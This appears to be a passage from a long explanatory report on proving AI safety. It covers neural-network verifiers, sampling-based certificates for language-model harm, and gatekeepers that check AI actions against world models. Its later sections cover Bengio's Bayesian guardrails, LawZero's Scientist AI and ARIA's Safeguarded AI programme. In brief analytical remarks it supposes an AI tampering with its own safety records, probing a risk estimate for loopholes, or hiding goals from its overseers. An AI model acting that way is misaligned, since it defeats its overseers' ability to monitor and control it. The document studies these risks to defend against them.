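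Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs, which can lead to incorrect answers. The competition's organizers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, whose author traced some of its errors to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which AI agents mostly wrote over two months, had none and came second. Some researchers have built verifiers that produce proofs a separate checker can confirm. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. For now, the whole verifier is usually part of the trusted base.

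Many verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round, so the mathematical model being verified differs slightly from the network that runs. An input very near the boundary between two labels can get one label in the mathematical model and another on the actual machine.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and stable under changes of up to 2/255 per color value. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were provably correct and stable under changes of that size. A wider version of the first network labelled 85.4% correctly, but its provable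 share fell to 60.3%. The verifier also ran out of time on 14.3% of images instead of 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Year-to-year progress is hard to measure because the problems change. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the competition's main track, and the 2026 competition had 24.

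### From images to text

Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released language model that is no longer among the strongest, has about 70 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and about a million times as many as the competition's transformers. A language model also runs once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next run. A proof about a whole reply would have to cover hundreds of runs.

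It also isn't obvious what should count as a "small change" to text. In a common approach, used for the competition's sentence classifiers, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence, such as a patient's request for medical advice, and draw the smallest box in this space of numbers that contains all of them. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

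α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Neither result translates neatly back into language. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proof also begins after the language model has done its work, so it covers the small classifier and takes the larger network for granted.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and applies bounds to the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt shift slightly. For shifts of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. Replacing one word would normally shift those numbers much further. The result isn't a strict proof, because the bounds include a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment.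 With a factor of 1.5, they certified 54% of samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. A factor of 2.0 removed the errors they could detect.

### Guarantees from sampling

Other methods avoid the network's internals and simply run it many times, so they can handle much larger models. One of them, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an input, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common answer has probability $p$, where $p$ is greater than one half. Then no change to the input smaller than

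$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $R$ measures ordinary straight-line distance. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. The formula works because a small shift in the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not the original network. It has a small chance of being wrong because the developer estimates $p$ from samples. For text, developers can delete or mask random words instead of adding noise, which protects against changes to a limited number of words. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. The method works on a network of any size in principle, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of noisy copies.

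Such guarantees weaken as a conversation gets longer, just as a guarantee about a running system weakens the longer it runs. If each reply is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that 100 replies in a row are all safe is only about 0.37. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains better guarantees by grouping similar conversation states and separately bounding what happens within and between groups. In tests on six language models, the observed safety was higher than the certified bounds.

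A statistical certificate bounds the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a prompt drawn from a distribution the developer specifies. The developer draws a random sample of prompts, counts the harmful replies and calculates the bound with a standard formula. *Lumos* (2025), from Gagandeep Singh's research group, lets people write the distribution as a short program. One of its examples starts from a network of questions designed to draw out catastrophic information, in which questions with similar meanings are linked. This example is one of the few formal specifications in this field that mention catastrophe.

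If a model gives no harmful reply to 1,000 prompts drawn this way, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful replies is below 0.3%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a similar bound for a model with safety filters around it. By its formula, 10 harmful replies in 1,000 would give an upper bound of just under 2% at the same confidence. Like the self-driving car's test miles, such samples provide little evidence about attackers, who choose their own prompts.

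*BEAVER* (2025) adds a stricter calculation for each prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a verifier can explore the most likely replies and add up their probabilities. If the replies explored so far that break a rule add up to 30%, and those that follow it add up to 50%, the chance of a violation must be between 30% and 50%, because the remaining 20% could go either way. Sampling error arises only when the researchers generalize from a sample of prompts to the whole distribution.

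BEAVER applied this to models as large as Llama-3.3-70B, using prompts that included attempts to bypass their safeguards. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in its privacy test were risky for each of the five models. In the toxicity test, the figure was at least 83% for Llama-3.3-70B and two other models, and at least 14% for the safest. These are lower bounds on risk, so they certify that the models are unsafe. This may be the method's most practical use today, because a regulator could act on such a result without anyone having to prove that a model is safe.

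*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims for a guarantee that holds for every prompt, including those from attackers. Suppose a bank's chatbot should discuss only banking. A second model, trained on banking text, assigns a very low probability to a reply about explosives. The system lets a reply through only if the chatbot's probability for it is at most 1,000 times the second model's. No prompt can raise the chance of the explosives reply above that limit, which stays fixed because the second model doesn't receive the prompt. The weak point is the list of forbidden replies, which in principle contains everything that isn't about banking, but in practice the researchers use a finite set of examples.

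### Proofs that rely on an explanation

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on transformers trained to report the largest number in a list. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are about 17 million possible lists. Running the network on every list would prove how accurate it is, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all.

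Suppose researchers discover that the network picks out the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then bound how strongly the smaller numbers interfere, and use that bound to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of lists. If their explanation of the network is wrong or incomplete, the proof still holds but guarantees less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because the quality of the resulting bound is a test of the explanation.

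Gross and colleagues got shorter proofs, but only for single-layer transformers with some standard parts missing. Even there, they couldn't shorten the proof much for the part of the network that copies. Their main obstacle was what they call "structureless errors", small effects that the explanation of the network doesn't account for. A proof has to assume that each error does as much damage as possible, and the assumed damage grows as the errors combine.

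The same thing happens in larger models. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with simplified versions and measures the error of each. Its developers proved in Lean that the difference between the simplified network $\hat{F}$ and the original $F$ is at most

$$\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in block $i$ and $L_j$ is the most by which block $j$ can magnify a difference in its input. If no block magnifies anything, the errors simply add up. If each of 20 blocks could magnify differences by 1.5, an error in the first would count about 2,200 times over. The developers could not prove limits for every block over all inputs, so they relied on measurements from sample text and some assumptions. They explicitly claim no guarantee for all possible inputs. The Lean proof covers the formula, but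 not the numbers that go into it.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume unexplained errors are typical rather than worst-case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, has explored this idea for outputs too rare to appear in testing. A system that handled a billion prompts a day would produce a one-in-a-billion behavior about once a day.

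Sampling can't measure such a rate without an impractical number of prompts. A developer who ran a million prompts would almost certainly see no instances, whether the true rate was one in $10^{10}$ or one in $10^{20}$. The Center's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines a test case simple enough to study: how often a small language model ranks one particular token as the most likely next token, over a stated distribution of prompts.

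A later method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps. It scores each prompt by how close the model is to producing the target token. It then estimates how often prompts score above a low threshold, how often those prompts score above a higher one, and so on. If there are nine steps, and one in ten of the remaining prompts passes each, the overall rate is one in a billion. Each step needs perhaps thousands of samples, whereas direct testing would need billions.

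Researchers have tried these methods on probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. The methods produce a reasoned estimate with no bound on its error. That seems acceptable when the alternative is a proof nobody can find or a test in which the behavior never occurs. But the behavior researchers tested, choosing a particular next token, is far simpler than carrying out a deceptive plan. An estimate also depends on the distribution of prompts, so it could miss a behavior that appears only in situations nobody thought to include.

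### Stable behavior can still be dangerous

A proof that small changes to a prompt don't affect a language model's behavior doesn't show that the behavior is safe. A model that correctly explains how to make a nerve agent, however the user words the question, is perfectly robust. Such a proof would be more useful if it started from a dangerous request that the model refuses, because it would then show that the model also refuses close variants. But people who get around safeguards often use long invented stories or foreign languages, and the proof wouldn't cover prompts so different from the original wording.

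People want a guarantee that no text will make the model give serious help towards a catastrophe. Nobody has formally specified this property, so all the methods above use a substitute, such as a list of forbidden replies or a set of sampled questions. If a second AI model judges which replies are harmful, its mistakes become part of the specification gap.

I doubt that a definition of harm based on the text alone could ever be adequate. The same paragraph about a virus might help a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and a dangerous procedure can be spread over ten harmless-looking conversations. Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it and what they already have. A specification of harm would therefore have to describe part of the world as well as the text.

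Another reason to expect limited benefits from proofs about language models is that they aren't needed for properties that are simple to specify. If a property of a reply is simple enough to write down precisely, such as "contains no sequence from this list", an ordinary program can check each reply before the user sees it. Proofs about the network's internals would matter most for properties that can't be detected by checking the output, such as whether the model is deceiving its developers, and those are the hardest to specify.

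Checking outputs one at a time works less well for a machine that has to act immediately. An aircraft can't reject a bad turn advisory and wait for a better one unless it has a safe backup, so it is useful to know in advance that the network will never issue a bad one. Verified networks could therefore help soonest in preventing failures of critical infrastructure, where the networks can be small, their inputs are physical quantities, and engineers already have written limits for them.

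The networks in the power-grid benchmark predict how much each generator should produce for a given demand for electricity. α,β-CROWN proved in 62 of 69 cases that the worst violation of limits on things like voltage and line capacity stays within a set tolerance, and it found counterexamples in six more. The benchmark's designers admit that the changes in demand they consider don't exactly match physical laws. Even with realistic changes, the proof would cover only the network's proposed settings. Whether the grid keeps supplying power also depends on how it responds to those settings, so a proof of that would have to cover both the network and the grid.

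## Can an AI's actions be proved safe against a model of the world?

Engineers can prove that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits if they have an accurate mathematical description of how the machine responds. In principle, the same reasoning extends to a powerful AI system that runs an electricity grid or a laboratory, but the description would have to be far larger and allow for what people do. Nobody has yet proved this kind of safety for an AI system that acts in the open world, and the British programme that aimed to make such proofs a condition of deploying powerful AI has changed its plans.

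### What the guarantee is made of

Dalrymple and colleagues describe guaranteed safe AI as having three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model must predict the effects of any output the AI might give. It must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept. The verifier determines how well the AI system meets the specification in that model.

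In symbols, let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ the things it can observe. A policy $\pi$ is the AI's rule for choosing an action from what it has seen and done so far. The world model $m$ and the specification $\psi$ are functions:

$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)), \qquad \psi(\pi, m) \in [0,1]$$

Here $\Delta$ stands for probability distributions over what happens next, and $\mathcal{P}$ means that the model returns a set of them. One distribution is enough to describe a pump with a known failure rate, but the model needs a set to describe an operator whose probability of opening a hatch is unknown. The verifier then has to show that the plant stays safe whatever the operator does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because a readable and highly accurate model of human behavior would amount to a human-level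 AI system.

The specification $\psi$ might be the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that the plant runs for a year without an explosion. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permitted range, such as above 0.9999. The scale has a ceiling because an AI system that maximizes an unlimited score always gains by pushing the score higher. Once a system fully satisfies a bounded specification, it has nothing more to gain.

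The definition covers guarantees of very different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts. So does an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computation, although it could be badly wrong after a week of computing. Dalrymple and colleagues seem aware of this, because they also grade each component by how much safety it would provide. They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. This requirement excludes estimates with no bound on their error after a finite time.

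| Component | Scale | Low on the scale | In the middle | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | A trained simulator nobody can inspect (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law (4) |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | Human judges' intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
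| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Ad hoc tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proved bound on the probability of failure (9) |

A single system can use models with different levels of rigor, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The looser models are harder to build. Engineers can write a model of an aircraft by hand, but probably not one of an economy. One suggestion is to have language models write the world model as a program that people can read and audit, though the program's predictions may not be accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro make a more ambitious proposal, which is to build everything up from physics.

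One reason to use a world model, rather than verify the AI's policy directly, is that the model may be easier to write and check than the network that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the same may be true of the world. They admit that only experience can settle this for a given domain.

### A gatekeeper decides on one action

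A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI's output take effect only after checking a safety guarantee for it. Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a chemical tank, and the specification requires that the pressure never exceed, say, 10 bar.

1. The AI proposes to open the inlet for five minutes.
2. The gatekeeper reads the gauge, which shows 6 bar and is accurate to within 0.2.
3. In the world model, an open inlet raises the pressure by 0.4 to 0.6 bar per minute. The valve can take up to a minute to close, and the pressure then stays constant.
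4. The gatekeeper calculates the highest pressure the model allows:

$$6.2 + (5 + 1) \times 0.6 = 9.8$$

5. This is below 10, so the gatekeeper opens the valve.

If the AI had asked for six minutes, the gatekeeper would have blocked it because the highest possible pressure was 10.4 bar, even though the most likely pressure was only about 9.5 bar. A gatekeeper that works from the worst case will block some actions that would have been harmless, and it will block more of them if its model is less precise.

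The calculation must include the extra minute because a gatekeeper that checked only the five minutes in the request could approve a command that left the tank near its limit with the inlet still open. Each approved action has to end in a state where the plant can remain safe or a trusted backup can take over.

The gatekeeper's check, like the folder gate's, doesn't depend on why the AI made its request. In a more complicated plant, the AI could also supply a proof that its plan is safe for the gatekeeper to check. Developers could instead verify a whole policy before they deploy it. Checking one action at a time is easier because the proof starts from a known state and covers a limited period, but the check has to finish before the decision is due.

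Suppose the liquid in the tank starts a gas-producing reaction that the model leaves out. The pressure then passes 10 bar even though the gatekeeper's arithmetic is correct. A monitor could detect that the pressure had risen by 0.8 bar in a minute, more than the model permits, and activate the backup. Venting the tank would be a better backup than only closing the inlet, which relies on the model's mistaken assumption about where the pressure comes from.

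A pressure limit is easy to write down, but harm is harder to define for a general-purpose assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that uses causal models, which describe how outcomes would change if someone acted differently. Under this definition, an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the backup vents the tank and ruins the batch, when slow cooling would have saved it. Venting caused harm if the default is a normal day's production, but not if the default is the explosion that would otherwise have happened. Someone has to choose the default for every situation the assistant might meet, and Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition only a starting point.

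An approximate definition of harm may be fine for an assistant that isn't trying to exploit it. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against the measure. So an AI that is better at planning needs a more accurate specification.

### A certificate for systems that involve chance

The tank calculation was short because the worst case was easy to find. Many systems have no useful worst case, because a long enough run of bad luck could cause any controller to fail. For these systems, a verifier can use a certificate to bound the probability of disaster, even over an unlimited period.

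A barrier certificate handles the simpler case without probabilities. It is a function that is zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive in every unsafe state. If no step that the model allows can take it from zero or below to a positive value, the system never becomes unsafe. A supermartingale certificate extends the idea to chance. It is a function $V$ of the system's state that meets these conditions:

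- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of $V$ after the next step is no higher than its value now.

If the system starts in state $x_0$, then:

$$P(\text{the system ever reaches an unsafe state}) \le V(x_0)$$

To see why, imagine that the system freezes as soon as it enters an unsafe state. Let $x_n$ be its state after $n$ steps. The average value of $V$ never rises, so after $n$ steps it is still at most $V(x_0)$. But $V$ is at least 1 in every run that has ended in an unsafe state, and at least zero in every other run. The average is therefore at least as large as the fraction of runs that became unsafe:

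$$P(\text{unsafe by step } n) \le E[V(x_n)] \le V(x_0)$$

This holds for every $n$, so it holds however long the system runs. The verifier only has to check one step from each state rather than whole histories.

Consider a counter that starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. Reaching 10 is a disaster, and the process stops for good at 0. Take $V(x) = x/10$. It is never negative between 0 and 10, and it equals 1 at the danger point. From any position in between, its average after the next step is:

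$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{x+1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{x-1}{10} = \tfrac{x}{10}$$

The average stays the same, so all the conditions hold. The probability of ever reaching 10 is at most $V(1)$, or 10%, and for this walk the bound is exact.

Suppose the real counter moves up with probability 0.6. A standard formula for such walks gives the true chance of disaster:

$$\frac{1 - (0.4/0.6)}{1 - (0.4/0.6)^{10}} \approx 0.34$$

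The theorem about the fair walk is still true, but the real system is more than three times as dangerous as the guarantee implied. A proof checker couldn't detect the problem, because the mistake is in the number 0.5, which came from the world model.

Small modelling errors do more damage when the promised risk is low. If the danger point is further away, the fair walk gets a more impressive certificate, but the true risk hardly falls:

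| Danger point | Proved bound, fair walk | True chance if upward probability is 0.51 | True chance if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11.9% | 33.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.0% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 33.3% |

An error of one percentage point in the model means the last system is about 39 times as dangerous as certified. Monitoring would help only slowly, because a monitor needs around 100 steps to tell a probability of 0.6 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence, and around 10,000 to tell 0.51 from 0.5, while the counter can reach the danger point of 10 in nine steps.

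A more cautious verifier would let the world model include every upward probability up to 0.6. A different certificate covers the whole range:

$$V(x) = \frac{1 - (2/3)^x}{1 - (2/3)^{10}}$$

It starts at 0.34, so the guarantee is only that the risk is at most 34%, even if the walk turns out to be fair. The guarantee now accounts for the uncertainty, but a regulator who required a risk below 20% would have to reject a system whose real risk might be 10%.

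For a real machine, the hard part is finding $V$. Ammann proposes that AI systems search for it, often in the form of a trained neural network, and that a small trusted program check the result. This division of work is sensible because a wrong guess wastes only computing time. But the check still has to cover every state. If both the controller and $V$ are neural networks, it runs into the same loose bounds and multiplying cases that limit proofs about networks in general.

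### When nobody knows which model is right

In the random walk, the verifier could have estimated the upward probability from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the risk of an action when many theories of the world are still plausible. It compares these theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the expert who correctly predicts a disaster, so it is safer to act on the most pessimistic forecast from any expert who is still credible.

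The method starts with a prior, a probability for each theory before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories by their updated probability, called the posterior. A theory stays on the list if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every time and for every action:

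$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{theories on the list}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

The proof uses the same reasoning as the supermartingale certificate. Suppose there are only two theories, that the counter's upward probability is 0.5 or that it is 0.6, with equal prior probability, and that 0.5 is correct. Each upward step multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.2, and each downward step multiplies them by 0.8. These factors average to 1, so the odds against the true theory don't rise on average. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is these odds plus 1, so it starts at 2 and doesn't rise on average either. For the true theory to drop off a list with $\alpha$ at 2.5%, this inverse would have to rise above 40. The chance that it ever does is at most 2/40, or 5%.

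A gatekeeper with a limit of 20% would refuse to start the counter while both theories were on the list, because one of them predicts a 34% chance of disaster. If the counter is fair, removing the other theory would typically take around 180 observed steps. The gatekeeper could then approve the action with a bound of 10%. Those observations would need to come from a safe source, such as records of similar machines.

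The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates. If the true upward probability were 0.7, the chance of disaster would be about 57%, and both theories on the list would understate it. Even when the true theory is included, nobody knows its prior probability, which determines how small $\alpha$ must be. If that prior were one in a million, $\alpha$ would have to be below one in 20 million to keep $\delta$ at 5%. With $\alpha$ that small, almost any strange theory could be enough to block an action.

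Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from one fixed source. The gatekeeper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the data an AI collects as it acts are not independent.

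The researchers tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a description of ten zeros and ones, and its average reward depends on how well that description matches a hidden pattern. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns serves as a theory. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each type of guardrail.

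With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected nearly every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. For levers with a 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk. Between these extremes, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. On this evidence, the pessimistic bound has no clear practical advantage over the average, although its theorem is stronger.

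Another guardrail, which had access to the hidden pattern, still allowed many explosions when it accepted any pull with a risk of up to 10%. The limit applied to each pull separately, so if all 25 pulls carried a 10% risk, the machine would explode in about 93% of episodes. Keeping the risk of a whole episode below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull.

The theory also applies to an AI system that interferes with its own safety records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when the records show harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so both are likely to stay on the list if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the gatekeeper can block tampering without having seen an example of it.

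### LawZero's predictor

Real gatekeepers couldn't list every theory of the world, so Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities. Such a network could make mistakes or have aims of its own. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with $40 million from philanthropic backers, in June 2025. LawZero is developing a predictor called Scientist AI, which would judge whether another AI system's actions might cause harm and block those that are too risky.

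LawZero has published a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". When the data include a threat or a boast, the predictor has to explain why its author wrote it and has no reason to imitate it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* gives "humans breathe oxygen" and "the earth is flat" as examples of the demonstrably true and false statements behind the model. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, so it gains nothing from a forecast that manipulates people.

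To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many separate questions. The argument assumes that training doesn't push it to do so and penalizes the inaccuracy this would require. It also assumes that such predictors are very rare among the networks that training could start from. If so, the chance of ending up with one is small. LawZero proposes experiments to test these assumptions. The argument depends on them because a small unnoticed incentive in training could produce a coordinated pattern that would almost never arise by chance.

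LawZero acknowledges that the argument does not cover some risks, including deliberate misuse, isolated accidental errors and larger agentic systems that developers might build on the predictor. Accidental errors matter a great deal when the predictor serves as a gatekeeper. If it mistakenly approved one in every 10,000 harmful actions, and the errors were independent, an agent that submitted 50,000 harmful variations would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues write that the agent proposing actions may learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate, which they list as an open problem.

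LawZero also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety because they reinforce each other. That may be true of the predictor's honesty, but using the predictor in a guardrail still requires choosing how cautious to be, and in the slot-machine test caution meant losing most of the reward. In November 2026 Be Giant wrote that Mila, the Montreal AI institute, was still building Scientist AI.

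### How far proofs about controllers have got

Proofs about actions are most advanced where engineers know the surroundings well enough to describe them by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues call it routine to write safety specifications for automatic controllers, such as a probabilistic guarantee that a robot avoids collisions or a guarantee that a control policy keeps a drone inside a safe region. Engineers have also written world models for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars.

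The systems that contain neural networks are small. The ACAS Xu proofs cover networks of 300 neurons and concern one advisory at a time. To prove that two aircraft never collide, a verifier would also have to model how each aircraft responds, feed its new position back into the network, and repeat this for the whole encounter. Loose bounds at one step would widen the range of possible positions at the next. The power-grid proofs also leave out the grid's response.

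Size is a problem for the world model as well. A verifier that divided each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into 100 intervals would have 10 billion combinations to check. A drone's position, speed, orientation and rotation take 12 numbers to describe, which would make $10^{24}$ combinations if divided the same way. A certificate can avoid the need to check every combination if its conditions follow from a formula, which is why researchers put so much effort into finding good certificates.

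Dalrymple and colleagues describe what a complete guarantee might require for a self-driving car. The specification would be a list of rules ranked by priority. The world model would be a set of scenarios covering other road users, the road layout, the time of day and the weather, along with the preferences of the people involved. Outside these scenarios, the backup system would follow a shorter list of rules that depend on weaker assumptions. They offer this as a design and do not claim that anyone has verified such a car.

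Their other examples include a climate agent that proposes geoengineering schemes, each with a proof that it would stabilize the climate without damaging ecosystems. The proof would need a model of the climate and ecosystems that was reliable under conditions nobody has observed. The logic would be the same as for the tank, but almost all the risk would come from errors in the model.

Some results that sound like proofs about actions are proofs about software. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defense research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered the helicopter's software but did not cover where it would fly.

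### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to demonstrate gatekeepers on problems of commercial size. David Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as programme director, published the original thesis in February 2024. He aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann, he hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive at the time, said that a proof of concept would change how people think about AI safety (ARIA, 2024).

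The programme had three areas of work. The first would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second would develop the machine learning. ARIA planned to give £18 million for this to one non-profit organization with strong governance and security, and it funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. The third would apply the resulting gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

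In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the previous four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the money was supposed to produce. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team, the officer asked why they didn't stop immediately.

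Ammann, writing in May 2026, adds a political reason: an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. This reason is arguably the more important of the two, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that run behind it, so its value depends on nearly every developer of dangerous systems agreeing to use one. The programme now aims to strengthen what a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, might attack. A water company, for example, can install verified software without anyone else's agreement, and the software protects it even from AI systems that have no gatekeeper.

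Neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers don't work, since ARIA did not build one and see it fail. But a major planned test of the idea, in which a gatekeeper AI would have been trained for the purpose and used in several industries, will not happen in its original form.

The tools could still serve that purpose later. Ammann wants a common language in which people and AI systems can describe machines that mix software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. A database would accept certain changes only with a valid proof, and other tools would help people examine the specifications the proofs rely on. The plans still include controllers for energy, transport and medical devices, each with a monitor and a backup, but the work on physical systems is at an early stage. One team in Ammann's programme has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built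 mathematical models of the processes they described. This is groundwork for a world model, and it suggests that much of the effort goes into finding out what to model.

Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and results arrive sooner. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the open internet. Ammann's programme asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Such software has a precise specification and a mostly known environment, so it avoids the hardest parts of modelling the world.

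The new plan depends on AI systems in a different way from the old one. They will write most of the proofs, and a checker can reject a bad proof but can't detect a weak specification suggested by an AI. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI depend on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and she lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and in May 2026 she had not yet decided whether progress beyond cybersecurity would justify another call for applications before then.

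## Do the objections to proving safety in the open world succeed?

The boldest claim for formal verification is that it could counter every major catastrophic risk from AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes this claim about risks that include bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a longtime AI researcher.

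Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design program would release only designs that it could prove safe for humans. Neither the laboratory's DNA synthesizer nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. Software would carry its own proof, an idea the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s, and the chips in data centers would run only software whose proof they had checked. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

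That is certainly true of a mathematical object. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that it can be true of a laboratory or a drone. Omohundro and others replied at length in the discussion that followed.

### Proofs are about symbols

Engineers used formal verification to look for flaws in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. This could rule out some software failures, but it couldn't show that the rover would land safely. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%. He adds that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, someone would probably have produced one already.

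There is at least one partial counterexample. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that American regulators have since adopted. Their proof goes beyond software to how aircraft move. But it covers only part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

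Omohundro replied that engineers routinely rely on models of the physical world. Millions of bridges stand because their designers followed tested rules, and a proof checker could confirm that a new design follows them. Another participant objected that those rules protect against honest mistakes, but an AI system could deliberately search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses.

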